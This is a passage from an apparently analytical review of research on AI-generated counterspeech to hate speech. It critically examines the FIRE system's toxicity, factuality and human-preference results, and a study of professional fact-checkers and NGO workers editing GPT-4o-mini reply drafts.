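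| System | Toxicity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 0.016 | 0.969 |
| FIRE without web search | 0.017 | 0.832 |
| FIRE without the first model | 0.020 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, likelihood-tuned | 0.018 | 0.623 |
| HiPPrO | 0.018 | 0.605 |
| CoARL | 0.019 | 0.579 |

FIRE's reported toxicity is 11% lower than that of the best competing systems, a difference of 0.002. The researchers tested the difference against the tuned Llama and found it was not significant (p = 0.72). Removing web search changed toxicity by 0.001. CoARL scored 0.019 here, compared with 0.067 and 0.258 in earlier papers, so almost every system evidently scores very low on this test set, and it can't show whether evidence makes replies less toxic.

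Web search clearly improved factuality, although the measure favours it. A classifier checked whether each reply agreed with evidence the researchers had collected from the web, and most of the competing systems never saw that evidence.

Thirty raters preferred FIRE's argument to the tuned Llama's in 93% of comparisons, to HiPPrO's in 97%, and to CoARL's in 98%. They did not compare FIRE with the version that had no web search, so it is unknown how much the evidence contributed to these wins. The raters were also told that the best argument uses logical evidence and that toxic language is a mark of the worst, so a rude but persuasive reply was very unlikely to win.

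In the paper's example, someone claims that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. The tuned Llama's reply that integration "varies across countries" partly concedes the claim. FIRE's reply cites Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all Muslims. The rest of FIRE's reply is a general appeal to diversity and mutual respect, so evidence did not remove the stock phrases.

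FIRE needs about 4 GB of graphics memory, compared with 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and takes 2.5 to 3 seconds per reply, slightly longer than Llama. Its replies also depend on the search results. In an audit of 100 results, 92 came from institutional or mainstream sources, but the audit did not check whether the replies used them accurately.

None of these retrieval experiments measured what people did after reading a reply. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) did in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, where they posted 753 model-written replies to tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. The replies reduced engagement by over 20% for tweets with at least ten views. A future experiment could send replies with or without evidence at random and measure engagement in the same way. That would be a much better test than asking volunteers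 what might persuade someone else, and it would also show whether evidence helps outside private conversations such as the chatbot dialogues about antisemitic beliefs.

### What experts change

In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) asked professional counterspeech writers to edit a model's drafts. They prepared 108 messages that combined hate with misinformation, and GPT-4o-mini drafted three replies to each. The first reply followed fact-checkers' guidelines and used a fact-checking article, the second followed NGO guidelines and used a report on stereotypes, and the third combined both approaches.

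Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO workers then edited the drafts and left 40% of them unchanged. NGO workers changed about 70% of the drafts they saw, and fact-checkers changed about 45%. The words the editors deleted most often included "important" and "recognize", which came from the same kind of stock phrase that Bonaldi and colleagues had found in guarded replies. The editors also split long sentences and added context.

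One message said that even Obama thought it unfair to let people into the country without checks. The draft reply confirmed that Obama had expressed such concerns and ended by recognising immigrants' contributions to society. The editor made the reply more precise by adding that Obama had said this as a senator in 2005. The editor also cut the ending because it did not suit a fact-checker's neutral style, so the reply no longer defended immigrants.

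Six volunteers compared drafts with their edited versions, but only for the 78 most heavily edited pairs. They preferred the edited version 68% of the time for following the guidelines, 64% for giving precise and complete information, and 63% for sounding natural. Agreement among the volunteers was low, and on naturalness it was no better than chance.

A separate group of 37 people rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view, on a five-step scale:

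| Approach | Corrects the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Promotes empathy | Discourages agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' | 3.37 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 2.88 |
| NGO | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.71 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 2.91 | 3.13 |

The mixed replies corrected facts as well as the fact-checkers' replies did and promoted about as much empathy as the NGO replies. This is good evidence that a short reply can be both factual and warm. On the measure closest to persuasion, in the last column, the mixed replies were significantly better than the NGO replies. The paper concludes that they also beat the fact-checkers' replies, but it reports no test to support this.

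Martone and colleagues did not score toxicity. The bystander survey included no unedited drafts, so it is unknown whether editing made the replies more persuasive or only more accurate and pleasant to read.

Editing took 44 hours, or about eight minutes per reply, after five person-months of preparing guidelines, documents and messages. The researchers did not time the experts writing replies from scratch, so any time saved is unknown. When fact-checkers changed drafts written in their own style, they altered them so much on average that rewriting them would have taken comparable effort. Editors also still have to read the hateful messages, a burden that automation was supposed to relieve.
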